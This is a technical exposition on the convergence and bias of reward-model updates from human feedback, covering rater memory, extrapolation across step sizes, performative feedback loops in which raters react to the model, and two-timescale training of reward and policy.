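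The weight falls towards 0.2 during a tired spell and rises towards 1 during a fresh one. In both cases, each further label moves it less. But the pull grows with z², so it is four times as strong in the tired state. The weight gets close to 0.2 quickly, and the rest of the tired spell has little effect. The mean field does not capture this because it evaluates both kinds of label at the same fixed θ. The long-run average of the weight therefore lies above 0.543, and the error grows with the step size.

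| Step a | Long-run average | Error | Twice this average minus the average for 2a | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.5494 | 0.0066 | 0.5432 | 0.0003 |
| 0.0025 | 0.5587 | 0.0159 | 0.5447 | 0.0018 |
| 0.005 | 0.5727 | 0.0299 | 0.5491 | 0.0062 |
| 0.01 | 0.5964 | 0.0535 | 0.5613 | 0.0184 |

These are exact values for an unlimited number of labels, so collecting more data doesn't reduce the errors.

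For small step sizes a, the error is about 6.8a. In *Bias and Extrapolation in Markovian Linear Stochastic Approximation with Constant Stepsizes*, Huo, Chen and Xie (2022) prove that linear updates have a bias of this kind, proportional to a apart from smaller terms. For a class of hidden states that includes every two-state rater, they bound the coefficient of a by a constant times (1 − g)/g, where g is the spectral gap. Here g is 1 − 0.92 = 0.08, so the ratio (1 − g)/g is 11.5. For the slower rater, the ratio is 124 and the error grows to about 73a. With independent labels, g = 1 and there is no bias. A linear update also has no bias if the pull is equally strong in every state.

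### Richardson–Romberg extrapolation

Because the leading error is proportional to the step size, two runs are enough to cancel it. The learner keeps two copies of the parameters, updates one with step a and the other with step 2a, and averages each after a burn-in. If θ̄ is the zero of the mean field and b the coefficient of the bias, the two averages approach

θ̄ + ba + smaller terms and θ̄ + 2ba + smaller terms

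Doubling the result from the smaller step and subtracting the result from a step twice as large gives θ̄ plus only the smaller terms. In the example, extrapolating from steps of 0.005 and 0.01 cuts the error from 0.030 to 0.006. A single run would need a step of about 0.0009 to be as accurate, and would need about five times as many labels for the effect of its starting point to fade.

Both copies should use the same labels. For independent data, Keslin and Wu (2026), in *Strong Gaussian Approximation of Constant Learning Rate SGD*, show that shared labels give the extrapolated average the same limiting variance as a single run, whereas separate labels multiply it by five. The factor is 2² + 1² because the copies have weights 2 and −1 and their errors are independent. With shared labels, the errors are nearly equal, so the weighted sum has about the same error as a single run. The second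 copy therefore needs more memory and computation but no extra labels.

Using more step sizes can cancel more terms of the bias. In the linear theory of Huo and colleagues, using any number m of step sizes reduces the bias to order a^m. *Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) uses three step sizes to cancel the terms of order a and a². With steps of a, 2a and 3a, the weights are 3, −3 and 1. At a = 0.005, these weights reduce the error in the example to 0.0018.

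### What the logistic curve adds

The reward update is nonlinear, which creates a bias even when the pull doesn't depend on the rater's state. Take the original fresh-or-tired rater, who always compares the same pair. In the long run the average update must be zero, so the average prediction equals the average label:

E[σ(θ_t)] = 0.686

The average prediction is therefore correct at any constant step size, but the average parameter is slightly above the limit of 0.78. Around that limit, the logistic curve flattens as θ increases, so an upward fluctuation raises the prediction by less than an equal downward one lowers it, and the average parameter has to be higher to compensate.

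For a small step size a, the bias would be 0.093a if the labels were independent. Memory makes the variance of the fluctuations 1.66 times as large, which raises the bias to 0.154a. At a step size of 0.1, the bias is about 0.015, smaller than the standard error of 0.028 after averaging over 10,000 labels. A developer with this rater could ignore this bias, but the linear example shows that it can be much larger when the type of comparison changes with the rater's state.

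Huo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Collusion of Memory and Nonlinearity in Stochastic Approximation With Constant Stepsize*, prove the general formula

b = b_m + b_n + b_c

The term b_m comes from memory and occurs even when updates are linear. The term b_n comes from the curvature of the mean field and occurs even when labels are independent. The compound term b_c requires both memory and curvature. For the rater who always sees the same pair, b_m is zero, b_n is 0.093 and b_c is 0.061. Because b_c behaves like a product, slower raters and stronger curvature amplify each other's effect. Extrapolation cancels all three terms without requiring the developer to estimate them.

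### Conditions and rates

The 2024 theory of Huo and colleagues covers logistic regression with a quadratic penalty. It requires a smooth update, a pull that grows at least in proportion to the distance from the limit, and a hidden state that forgets its starting point at a geometric rate. The learner must also either project its parameters onto a ball or add a little continuous noise to each update. With n labels after the burn-in and mixing time τ, the mean squared errors are of order

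- a²‖b‖² + τ/n for averaging
- (aτ)³ + τ/n for extrapolation

apart from smaller terms and the remaining influence of the starting point. The burn-in must last about τ + log(1/(aτ))/(aμ) labels, where μ is the strength of the pull. As in the earlier bounds, the constants are far too strict to use for tuning. With a penalty of 0.01, the condition for the projected version limits the step to about 0.00000005 for the fresh-or-tired rater.

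Allmeier and Gast (2024), in *Computing the Bias of Constant-step Stochastic Approximation with Markovian Noise*, allow the state's transition probabilities to depend on the current parameters, so their result can cover raters who react to the learner. Extrapolation then leaves a bias of order a². They assume that the parameters stay in a bounded set and that the update and the transition probabilities are four times differentiable in θ. They also construct an example with periodic noise where the expected parameter keeps oscillating, although its average over time still has a fixed bias. The alternating teams of raters in the earlier example could produce such noise.

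*High-Order Error Bounds for Markovian LSA with Richardson-Romberg Extrapolation* (Levin, Naumov and Samsonov, 2026) proves that, for linear updates, the main error after extrapolation scales with the square root of the long-run variance divided by n, which is the best possible scaling. The bound includes a factor of 120e, or about 326, so it shows how the error scales but greatly overstates its size. In the paper's simulations with a two-state chain, steps of n^(−1/2) gave the smallest error with extrapolation but a large bias with averaging alone.

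Keslin and Wu find a similar division for independent data. With n labels and steps proportional to n^(−r), their limit theorems hold for r between ½ and 1 with averaging after a burn-in, and between ⅓ and ½ with extrapolation. Ignoring constants, the steps for 10,000 labels would be between 0.0001 and 0.01 with averaging, and between 0.01 and 0.046 with extrapolation. Extrapolation can use larger steps because it removes the leading bias, and larger steps reduce the influence of the starting point quickly enough that no burn-in is needed.

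All of these results require smoothness. *Prelimit Coupling and Steady-State Convergence of Constant-stepsize Nonsmooth Contractive SA* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2024) proves, for independent noise, that the bias is of order √a if the mean field has a kink at its zero. With steps of a and 2a, the usual weights would then leave 59% of the leading bias, and the weights that cancel it are about 3.41 and −2.41. The logistic update has no kink, but a reward model built from piecewise-linear units may have one.

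### Changing the schedule instead of the algorithm

A developer can also reduce the effects of memory by interleaving raters, taking one label from each in turn. Suppose the raters tire independently, and a rater's fatigue advances with each label they give. In the linear example with a step of 0.01, interleaving ten raters reduces the bias from 0.054 to about 0.02, and interleaving a hundred reduces it to about 0.001. The bias falls because, by a rater's next turn, later updates have partly erased the effect of that rater's previous label on the parameter.

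Interleaving alone barely changes the effective sample size. If ten raters who can be fresh or tired give 1,000 labels each, their 10,000 labels are still equivalent to about 6,000 independent ones, because interleaving leaves each person's answers as correlated as before. Having more people give fewer labels each helps, and a thousand raters giving ten labels each would raise the effective sample size to about 8,400.

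Spacing out a rater's labels reduces the correlation between them. If the rater's state has ten chances to change between labels instead of one, 10,000 labels are equivalent to about 9,600 independent ones, but collecting them takes longer. Discarding nine out of ten labels from an ordinary stream gives the same spacing but leaves only 1,000, equivalent to about 960 independent ones. For linear updates, the 2022 analysis by Huo and colleagues shows that keeping every c-th label has essentially the same effect on the bias and the speed of convergence as dividing the step size by c. A developer should therefore use a smaller step rather than discard labels.

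| Remedy | What it removes | What it costs or leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking steps | Fluctuations and constant-step bias, in the limit | Slower response to new labels, and sensitivity to the scale of the steps |
| Averaging | Fluctuations | Leaves the constant-step bias |
| Extrapolation | The leading term of the bias | A second copy of the parameters, and a smooth update |
| Interleaving raters | Much of the bias from memory, if there are enough raters | Many raters available at once, with little gain in effective sample size |
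| Spacing out labels | Correlation within a rater | Waiting time |

Running two step sizes also shows whether extrapolation is worth using. The average for 2a minus the average for a is approximately ba, the bias of the smaller-step run. In the linear example with a = 0.005, this difference is 0.024 and the true bias is 0.030. If the difference is small compared with the standard error, calculated from the effective sample size, plain averaging is enough.

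## Feedback that reacts to the learner

Reward updates can converge even when raters react to the model they are judging, if the reaction is weak enough. They converge to a stable point, a parameter value that fits the labels people give while that value is in use. This value can be far from one that fits the preferences raters would have had without the model's influence.

### The same step, praised or punished

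In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) hired people online to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a goal on a grid as fast as possible without crossing green cells. After each step, the trainer moved a slider between punishment and praise, which the researchers coded from −50 to 50.

The dogs followed a script. In the first two episodes, a "bad" dog walked straight through the green cells, an "alright" dog took a safe detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest safe route. In the third episode, every dog took the detour. The table shows how trainers rated the first step of that detour.

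| Earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The ratings after bad behaviour differed significantly from those of the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. Fatigue could explain why earlier studies found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, but it can't easily explain why one group praised the same step that another punished. The researchers had also told trainers in advance how good their dog was, which may have contributed to the difference. Either way, the ratings depended on what trainers believed about the learner, and no fixed score for the step fits all three groups.

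### Reading feedback as an advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that such ratings measure an action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the learner's current behaviour:

A(s, x) = Q(s, x) − V(s)

Q(s, x) is the expected total reward after taking action x in situation s and then following the current policy. V(s) is the average of Q over the actions the policy would take. Suppose the dog's three routes are worth 0, 5 and 10. The middle route's advantage, Q − V, is then +5 if the dog always takes the worst route, 0 if it always takes the middle one, and −5 if it always takes the best. The measured ratings had the predicted sign after bad and good behaviour, but after alright behaviour their mean was −18.3 rather than the predicted zero.

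Their algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), uses each rating f to change the policy directly, without a reward model:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + a_t f_t ∇π(x_t|s_t)/π(x_t|s_t)

Here θ denotes the policy's parameters, and π(x|s) is the probability of action x in situation s. Praise makes the action more likely, and punishment makes it less likely. If the average rating equals Q, the average update follows the gradient of the expected total reward, so the policy moves towards a local optimum.

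Ratings that equal the advantage work just as well. The probabilities of all actions sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero, and subtracting the same amount from every action's rating leaves the average update unchanged. A trainer who is 18 points too harsh on every action therefore does no harm on average, but a trainer who is too harsh on only some actions does. The dog experiment can't distinguish these two cases because it tested only one action.

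A reward learner that treats ratings as fixed scores can unlearn the best response if the ratings reflect advantage, Q − V. As the model adopts that response, V approaches the response's Q and its advantage falls to zero. The ratings fall with it, which lowers the learned score, and the model may then abandon the response. MacGlashan and colleagues describe this kind of unlearning in a robot trained with TAMER, an earlier method that learns a reward function from ratings.

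Comparisons avoid this problem because V cancels:

A(s, x) − A(s, x′) = Q(s, x) − Q(s, x′)

When two replies answer the same prompt and have no later consequences, the right-hand side doesn't depend on the policy. A rater whose standards rise as the model improves may score every reply lower and still choose correctly between two of them.

### What the COACH proofs ask of the trainer

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, analyse Episodic COACH, a variant of COACH for trainers who may give any of three kinds of feedback. It credits each rating to all earlier actions in the episode and multiplies the rating at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count.

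- With reward feedback, the trainer reports the immediate reward of each action. Adding up the discounted ratings that follow an action gives an estimate of its Q, so the average update is the policy gradient.
- Under policy feedback, the trainer gives 1 if the action matches a target policy and 0 otherwise. Only a policy that always matches the target earns the maximum, 1 + γ + γ² + …, so maximising the ratings recovers the target.
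- With advantage feedback, the advantages of later actions average to zero given the earlier ones. Crediting them to earlier actions adds noise but no bias.

The original COACH algorithm has no γ^t factor, which can change the policy it learns from immediate rewards. Suppose going left earns 4 now and 10 a step later, while going right earns 10 now. At γ = 0.5, left is worth 9 and right is worth 10, so going right is better. Without discounting, left is worth 14, so the algorithm learns to go left.

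The algorithm converges only to a local optimum or a saddle point. For policy feedback, Shah and colleagues also bound the loss in value by Wδ, where W is the largest absolute value of any policy and δ measures how far the learned action probabilities are from optimal ones. But they assume that δ is small, which convergence to a local optimum doesn't guarantee. The derivation also holds the policy fixed during an episode, although the algorithm updates it after every step, so the result is approximate unless the updates are small.

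The most important assumption in every theorem is a consistent trainer, whose feedback equals the reward, the target indicator or the advantage in every situation. Independent errors that average to zero would not change the average update. The proofs don't cover a trainer who switches from advantage to policy feedback halfway through, or who becomes harsher on difficult actions when tired. To give exact advantages, a trainer would also need to know the learner's policy, which people can only estimate by watching the learner. The simulations used computer-generated feedback on a 10-by-10 grid, so they don't test how closely real trainers meet the assumption.

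### Raters who echo the model

Comparisons lose their protection when the model changes which response a rater prefers. Suppose raters compare one pair repeatedly and their own reward gap is θ⋆, but they lean towards the model's current score θ. They might see the score, or they might have grown used to a model trained on it. If c measures the strength of this echo, they prefer the first response with probability σ(θ⋆ + cθ), and the mean field is

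h(θ) = σ(θ⋆ + cθ) − σ(θ)

The expected update is zero when θ⋆ + cθ = θ, so for c below 1 the limit is θ⋆/(1 − c). The table shows the limits for θ⋆ = 1. The last column gives the slope of the pull towards the limit, (1 − c)σ′(θ), which determines how fast the updates converge once they are near it.

| Echo c | Limit | Raters who then pick the first response | Pull near the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
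| −1 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 |
| 0 | 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 0.053 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 99.995% | 0.0000045 |
| 1 | none | approaches 100% | none |

A negative c describes contrarian raters, who favour whatever the model underrates. They shrink the gap instead of inflating it.

At c = 1, raters always favour the first response more than the model predicts, so the score rises forever, but so slowly that a developer could mistake it for convergence. Starting from 0 with steps of 1/t, a learner that follows the mean field reaches only about 1.96 after a million labels. At c = 0.5 it reaches about 1.44, well short of its limit of 2. At c = 0.9 the limit is 10, but even with a constant step of 0.1 the score takes about half a million labels to get from 0 to 9.

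Regularisation gives the c = 1 case a finite limit but does not correct it. With a penalty of λ = 0.01, the limit is about 3, and this value depends as much on the penalty as on the raters.

As with flattery, new labels from the same raters don't reveal the echo, but labels from raters who have had no contact with the model do. At c = 0.5 and θ = 2, these new raters pick the first response 73% of the time, while the exposed raters pick it 88% of the time. The log-odds are 1 and 2, and dividing their difference by θ gives c = 0.5. The learner can then predict exposed raters' labels with σ(θ + cθ) instead of σ(θ), which moves the limit of θ back to 1.

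Mixing in unexposed raters without such a correction helps less. At c = 1, the score converges to about 3.2 if a tenth of the labels come from unexposed raters, and to about 1.6 if half do.

### Stable points and sensitivity

The general theory of such feedback goes by the name of performative prediction. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that people produce while the learner uses θ, and let ℓ(θ; y) be the loss on a data point y. A stable point θ_S satisfies

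θ_S = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(θ; y) over y drawn from D(θ_S)

Refitting the model to the data that θ_S produces therefore gives θ_S again. In the echo example, θ⋆/(1 − c) is the stable point.

The sensitivity ε limits how strongly the data react:

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. For a yes-or-no label on one pair, it is the difference between the two probabilities of a yes. The logistic function's slope is at most ¼, so the echoing raters have a sensitivity of |c|/4.

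The reaction may also take time. For example, an echo could come from a habit m that moves part of the way towards the model's score after every label, with raters answering with probability σ(θ⋆ + cm). The labels then depend on the model's past scores through m. This is controlled Markov noise, meaning that the labels depend on a hidden state whose transition probabilities depend on θ. If the score were held fixed, m would converge to it, so the stable point is still θ⋆/(1 − c).

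### Li and Wai's theorem

Li and Wai (2021), in *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation*, prove convergence for a learner that takes one gradient step per sample while the data source reacts in this way. They make five main assumptions.

- For every possible data point, the loss is strongly convex with constant μ.
- The gradient of the loss changes by at most L per unit change in θ or in the data.
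- The data distribution D(θ), which the chain would reach if θ stayed fixed, has sensitivity ε below μ/L.
- The error in a single gradient grows at most in proportion to 1 + ‖θ − θ_S‖.
- For each θ, the Poisson equation has a solution, and the quantities the proof takes from it change smoothly with θ.

As with the earlier bias that grows with the distance from the solution, the pull μ has to outweigh the growth of the disturbance. The data have moved with θ, by at most ε‖θ − θ_S‖, which changes the average gradient by at most Lε‖θ − θ_S‖. If g(θ) is the average gradient at θ on the data that θ produces, then

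g(θ)·(θ − θ_S) ≥ (μ − Lε)‖θ − θ_S‖²

The pull survives if μ exceeds Lε.

Expanding the squared distance after one update gives

‖θ_{t+1} − θ_S‖² ≤ [1 − 2a_t(μ − Lε) + 2L²a_t²]‖θ_t − θ_S‖² + 2s²a_t² − 2a_t(θ_t − θ_S)·e_t

where s measures the size of the noise and e_t is the difference between the sample's gradient and its average under D(θ_t). If each sample were a fresh draw from D(θ_t), the last term would average to zero and the rest would give the result directly. With memory, Li and Wai split e_t using the Poisson equation. Each update also changes the chain that produces the next sample, which adds a further error. The smoothness assumption keeps that error of order a_t².

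The errors may grow with the distance from θ_S, so the proof must also rule out a runaway. It shows that small enough steps keep the mean squared distance bounded, without projection. The final bound has the form

E‖θ_t − θ_S‖² ≤ (a factor that shrinks to zero)·‖θ_0 − θ_S‖² + C a_t

With steps of c₀/(c₁ + t) and suitable constants, the mean squared error is of order 1/t, as it is for fresh noise. The constant C in this bound increases with the mixing time of the chain and grows without bound as ε approaches μ/L. The step-size condition requires c₀ to be at least about 4/(μ − Lε), so stronger reactions (larger ε) require a larger c₀.

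The condition on ε is strict for the reward update. As before, the strong convexity has to come from the penalty, so μ = λ. For one pair with z = 1, a unit change in the label changes the gradient by 1, so L = 1. With λ = 0.01, the theorem requires ε < 0.01, which means an echo below 0.04. The actual updates converge for every echo below 1, so they can still converge when the theorem's condition fails.

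The condition also does not account for the direction of the reaction. With contrarian raters (c = −1.5) and θ⋆ = 1, a learner that refits completely to each new batch moves from 0 to 1, then to −0.5, 1.75 and −1.63, in widening swings. The streaming update with small steps converges to 0.4, because the mean field points towards 0.4 from both sides.

Li and Wai prove a weaker result for nonconvex losses, such as those of neural reward models. With step sizes of order 1/√t, the parameters approach a region where the gradient of the expected loss is small. The size of the remaining gradient depends on how strongly the data react to the learner, and more samples don't eliminate it. In RLHF, the data also depend on a policy trained on the reward, and *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes this mapping as generally not ε-sensitive.

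### An experiment with a slow reaction

Li and Wai tested the theorem on a simple problem in which the learner estimates a mean by squared error, but the mean moves with the estimate θ. At each step, the data source draws a value from a normal distribution with mean 10 + 0.1θ and standard deviation 50. It then reports a weighted average of its last report and the new draw, with weight ρ on the draw. The stable point is 10/(1 − 0.1) ≈ 11.1. Here μ = L = 1 and ε = 0.1, so the theorem's condition holds comfortably.

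The squared error fell at the predicted rate of 1/t, whether the samples had memory or were fresh draws. Slower sources, with a smaller ρ, gave smaller errors because averaging old and new draws reduces the variance of each report. At ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation of a report is about 11.5 instead of 50.

The benefit is temporary, because successive reports are also more strongly correlated. If we ignore the small effect of the estimate on the data, a source with ρ = 0.1 halves the variance of the learner's fluctuations at a step size of 0.1 but reduces it by only 9% at a step size of 0.01. As the step size approaches zero, the stronger correlation cancels the benefit.

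A second experiment simulated loan applicants who change their data to improve their credit scores. When applicants adapted more slowly, the classifier took slightly longer to converge to the same stable point, which is the effect of memory that the theorem predicts.

### Why a stable point need not be optimal

An optimal point minimises the expected loss after taking the data's reaction into account. The gradient of that loss has two parts:

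E[∇ℓ(θ; y)] + E[ℓ(θ; y) ∇ log p_θ(y)]

where p_θ(y) is the probability or density of y under D(θ). The first part measures how changing θ improves the fit to the current data. The second measures how changing θ alters the data. A stable point makes the first part zero, and it can be optimal only if the second is zero as well.

In the estimation experiment, both parts are zero at 11.1. The reaction shifts the data without spreading them out, so once the estimate equals the mean, no further shift can reduce the average squared error.

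The echoing raters illustrate the general case. At c = 0.5, the second part equals −0.105 at the stable point of 2, so raising the score further would reduce the loss. The expected loss per label falls from 0.365 at a score of 2 to 0.025 at a score of 10 and tends to zero as the score grows, so there is no finite optimum. The loss falls because the learner pushes the raters towards unanimity, which makes their labels easier to predict. A developer who wants to know what people preferred before they met the model needs the raters' own gap, which is 1, rather than a stable or optimal point.

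*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) uses the same derivative of log p_θ to construct confidence regions and tests for stable points.

### Preferences that drift towards the model

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies how a model and its users' preferences influence each other over repeated training rounds. In each round, users pick one of several outputs, with probabilities that reduce to the Bradley–Terry model when there are only two outputs. The developer retrains the model on the chosen outputs, and the users' preferences then move part of the way towards the new model's average output.

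If the developer trains only on the chosen outputs, the model can end up producing a single output. This happens when that output is dominant enough at the start and users already like it enough, and users' preferences eventually align with it. Several outputs could each meet these conditions, so the starting point determines which one remains.

Adding reference data that don't depend on the model can remove this dependence on the starting point. Wei and colleagues prove that the system has a single equilibrium, and reaches it from any starting point, if the share of user-chosen data is small enough. But with rewards between −1 and 1 and a choice sharpness of 1, their bound on that share is only about 0.28%. At the sharpness of 5 in their main experiment, it is about one part in ten billion.

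In that experiment, an image generator trained only on chosen outputs went from about 10% aeroplanes to over 95% in 20 rounds when users initially favoured aeroplanes. When users initially favoured cats, it shifted towards cats. With 90% reference data, the classes stayed close to equal in both cases. This suggests that reference data helps in practice, but the theorem doesn't explain the result, because the experiment used far more user-chosen data than the bound allows. The experiment is also a weak test of drifting preferences, because users started with a complete preference for one class, and the same class would have dominated if their preferences had been fixed.

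### Bias that grows with past choices

The responses that raters see most often can affect the labels they give. *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann, 2025) models a hiring committee that favours candidates who resemble its members. Each hire joins the committee and strengthens its bias towards similar candidates. The paper treats hiring as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees a noisy reward only for the option it chose. On average, an option's observed reward is its true reward multiplied by f(share), where f is an increasing function and share is the fraction of past choices that went to that option.

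Suppose two options have true rewards of 0.4 and 0.6, and f(share) equals the share. If the worse option has received 70% of past choices, its apparent reward is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, and the better option's is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The worse option looks better whenever its share is above 60%, and choosing it again makes it look better still. Faw and colleagues prove that UCB, a standard algorithm that picks the option with the highest plausible reward, can lose reward in proportion to the number of choices. In their simulations, three standard algorithms sometimes favoured the worse option even when the initial bias favoured the better one.

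If the learner knew f, it could divide each observed reward by f(share), but this would multiply the variance by 10,000 for an option with a 1% share.

Their method chooses all remaining options equally often and drops one only when its average is clearly lower. This distorts the options' rewards equally, so in the example the observed rewards are 0.2 and 0.3. The order is right, although the difference has halved. If the number of choices n is known and large enough, the total loss grows only like log n, and the learner needn't know f. The method can still be slow, because the upper bound on the loss contains a factor of f(1/(15K))^(−2) for K options, which is 900 in this example.

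For a reward learner, the analogous precaution is to show raters the competing response styles equally often until the comparison is settled. This conflicts with the usual practice of showing mostly the responses that currently score highest. The precaution also depends on familiarity affecting every style through the same function f. If one style benefits more from exposure than another, showing them equally often still distorts their ratings by different amounts.

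### When no single stable point exists

If raters react abruptly, there may be no stable point. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, recall an example in which the outcome is 0 when the prediction is above ½ and 1 otherwise. A learner that refits to the latest outcome alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Raters who always choose the response that the model rates lower would produce the same pattern. Even if raters react smoothly, finding a single stable point can be computationally intractable once ε exceeds μ/L.

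Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by allowing a mixture, in which the developer picks one of the learner's past parameter values at random each time. A mixture is stable if no fixed θ would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. They prove that the values visited by any deterministic low-regret learner form a mixture that is stable up to an expected gap of at most the learner's regret divided by the number of labels T. This holds however strongly the feedback reacts to the learner, even if the reaction is discontinuous.

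As noted for Elo, the regret bound holds for any sequence of labels, including labels that depend on the learner. The remaining term, the difference between the observed losses and their expected values given the past, is a martingale. A version for raters who react to the whole history of models compares average losses along the actual run in the same way.

This guarantee covers the basic reward update if the learner projects its parameters onto a bounded set and uses steps proportional to 1/√t. The gap is at most 1.5GR/√T, where G bounds the gradient and R is the diameter of the set. For one pair with scores between −5 and 5, G = 1 and R = 10, so the bound after 10,000 labels is 0.15 per label. By comparison, a score of 0 has a loss of 0.69 per label, so the bound is informative but not tight.

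The theorem's stable solution can be far from the raters' own preferences. With an echo of c = 1, the projected learner drifts towards 5 and is stable there because no allowed score fits the resulting labels better, even though the raters' own gap is still 1. Farina and Perdomo also cite worst-case examples in which the stable solution has the highest expected loss of all. A follow-up, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), finds stable mixtures with exponentially fewer deployed models, which matters if the learner must deploy each model to real users to observe their reaction.

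### Stable and optimal policies

In a long conversation, a model's policy can change what users say next as well as how they rate a reply. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, shows that mixtures are then no longer enough. The study distinguishes two goals. Local stability means that no small change to the policy would improve results in the situations the deployed policies encounter. Global stability means that no other policy would do better in the environments those policies produce, even a policy that would lead to very different situations.

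A mixture of policies can reach local stability at a rate of 1/√T however the environment reacts. But Mandal constructs a case in which a policy is exactly locally stable while every mixture stays a fixed distance from global stability. To bring mixtures near global stability, Mandal uses a bound, ε_P, on how much the probabilities of the next situation can vary with the policy. Even then, the best algorithm that learns only from the conversations it has leaves a gap to global stability of at least order γε_P/(1 − γ). This lower bound is zero when γ = 0, so it comes from reactions that affect later turns, not from changes in how users rate a single reply.

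In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) aim for the optimal policy instead, because a stable one can fall short of it by a fixed amount. Retraining can't close this gap, since each round treats the current environment as fixed. Their algorithm compares the values of slightly different policies, each in the environment it produces, so it measures a policy's effect on the environment as well as its direct effect on reward. They prove that the algorithm converges in polynomial time if every situation occurs often enough, the environment reacts smoothly, and a bonus for varied behaviour is large relative to the reaction. A large bonus also keeps the policy more random than the reward alone would favour.

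Some algorithms score each policy with the reward function that results after people react to that policy. If a policy makes users easier to please, these algorithms count the higher ratings as an improvement. Before choosing such an algorithm, a developer has to decide whether changing the raters is an acceptable way to raise the reward.

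## Updating the reward and the policy together

A reward and a policy that train on each other's output can both converge if one eventually moves much more slowly than the other. The proof then splits into two simpler problems, one for each. A 2026 theorem extends this approach to noise with memory without projection, but it requires a data source that neither the reward nor the policy influences. When the policy moves faster, choosing the reward becomes an optimisation problem of its own, and the solution can differ from the reward that best fits the raters' feedback.

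### One variable frozen, the other settled

Suppose a policy chooses between two responses and produces the first with probability σ(ω), so ω is its log-odds. Raters lean towards whichever response the policy produces more often, and they prefer the first with probability σ(1 + cω). The learned reward gap θ follows the basic update. The policy follows the reward, with a KL penalty of weight β that pulls it towards choosing each response half the time. The average directions are

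σ(1 + cω) − σ(θ) for the reward, and θ − βω for the policy

Each direction contains both variables, so each variable has a moving target. Borkar's solution, published in 1997, is to give the two updates different step sizes. Let u be the fast variable, v the slow one and s a hidden state such as a rater's fatigue:

u_{t+1} = u_t + a_t F(u_t, v_t, s_{t+1})

v_{t+1} = v_t + b_t G(u_t, v_t, s_{t+1})

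The ratio b_t/a_t goes to zero. In the time u needs for a noticeable move, v hardly changes, so u approximately follows

du/ds = f(u, v), with v constant

where f is the average of F over the long-run distribution of the state. Suppose this equation takes u to a single value U(v) from every starting point. By the time v has moved noticeably, u is already close to U(v), so v approximately follows

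dv/ds = g(U(v), v)

where g is the average of G. If this second equation takes v to a single value v⋆, the pair should converge to (U(v⋆), v⋆). Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, compare the scheme to a nested loop in which the outer variable doesn't have to wait for the inner loop to finish.

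If the reward is the fast variable in the example, θ settles at 1 + cω while ω is held fixed. The policy then follows dω/ds = 1 − (β − c)ω, so ω converges to 1/(β − c). With β = 0.5 and c = 0.25, the limits are ω = 4 and θ = 2. At these limits, the policy produces the first response 98% of the time, and the learned gap θ is twice the raters' own gap of 1.

If β is no larger than c, the policy's log-odds grow without bound. The policy turns a reward gap of θ into log-odds of θ/β, so a weak KL penalty amplifies the raters' echo. With the same raters, the gap doubles at β = 0.5, but the log-odds grow without bound at β = 0.2.

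### How slowly the two step sizes separate

A common choice of step sizes is a_t = t^(−0.6) for the fast variable and b_t = t^(−0.9) for the slow one. The table shows whether they satisfy the conditions of Mahadevan and colleagues and the classical condition on squared steps.

| Condition | Fast, t^(−0.6) | Slow, t^(−0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Steps decrease to zero | Yes | Yes |
| Steps have an infinite sum | Yes, since 0.6 ≤ 1 | Yes, since 0.9 ≤ 1 |
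| Relative drop from one step to the next is at most a constant times the step | About 0.6t^(−0.4) times the step | About 0.9t^(−0.1) times the step |
| Step size times the accumulated noise goes to zero | Order t^(−0.1) | Order t^(−0.4) |
| Squared steps have a finite sum (classical) | Yes, about 5.6 | Yes, about 1.9 |
| Slow step divided by fast step goes to zero | t^(−0.3) | t^(−0.3) |

Both exponents in the fourth row must exceed ½ because the row assumes that the accumulated noise grows like √t, apart from a very slowly growing factor. The noise grows this way when the hidden state has finitely many values and can get from any value to any other. According to Mahadevan and colleagues, any two exponents above ½ and up to 1 satisfy the step-size conditions if the slow variable has the larger one.

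The conditions hold, but the step sizes separate slowly. The slow step is 0.063 times the fast one after 10,000 updates, 0.016 times after a million, and 0.001 times only after ten billion. Until then, treating the slow variable as frozen and the fast one as settled is a rough approximation.

The slow variable also slows down over time. The distance it travels along its differential equation is the sum of its step sizes, which is about 16 after 10,000 updates and 30 after a million, so the last 990,000 updates move it less far than the first 10,000. With β = 0.3 and c = 0.25, the policy's equation closes the distance to the limit at a rate of 0.05 per unit of this sum. Even if the reward were always exactly settled, 46% of the initial distance would remain after 10,000 updates and 22% after a million.

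Exponents further apart make this worse. With 0.51 and 1, the ratio reaches 0.001 after about 1.3 million updates instead of ten billion, but the slow steps add up to only about 15 by that point.

### Convergence without assuming that the parameters stay bounded

As in the single-variable case with Markov noise, the parameters could diverge before the averaging takes effect. With two variables, each can also make the other diverge, because a large v gives u a large target and a large u can make v larger still. Borkar's 1997 proof assumed that the parameters stay bounded and that the noise is independent. Lakshminarayanan and Bhatnagar removed the first assumption in 2017 but kept the second. Mahadevan and colleagues remove both, and their theorem allows the hidden state to be unbounded.

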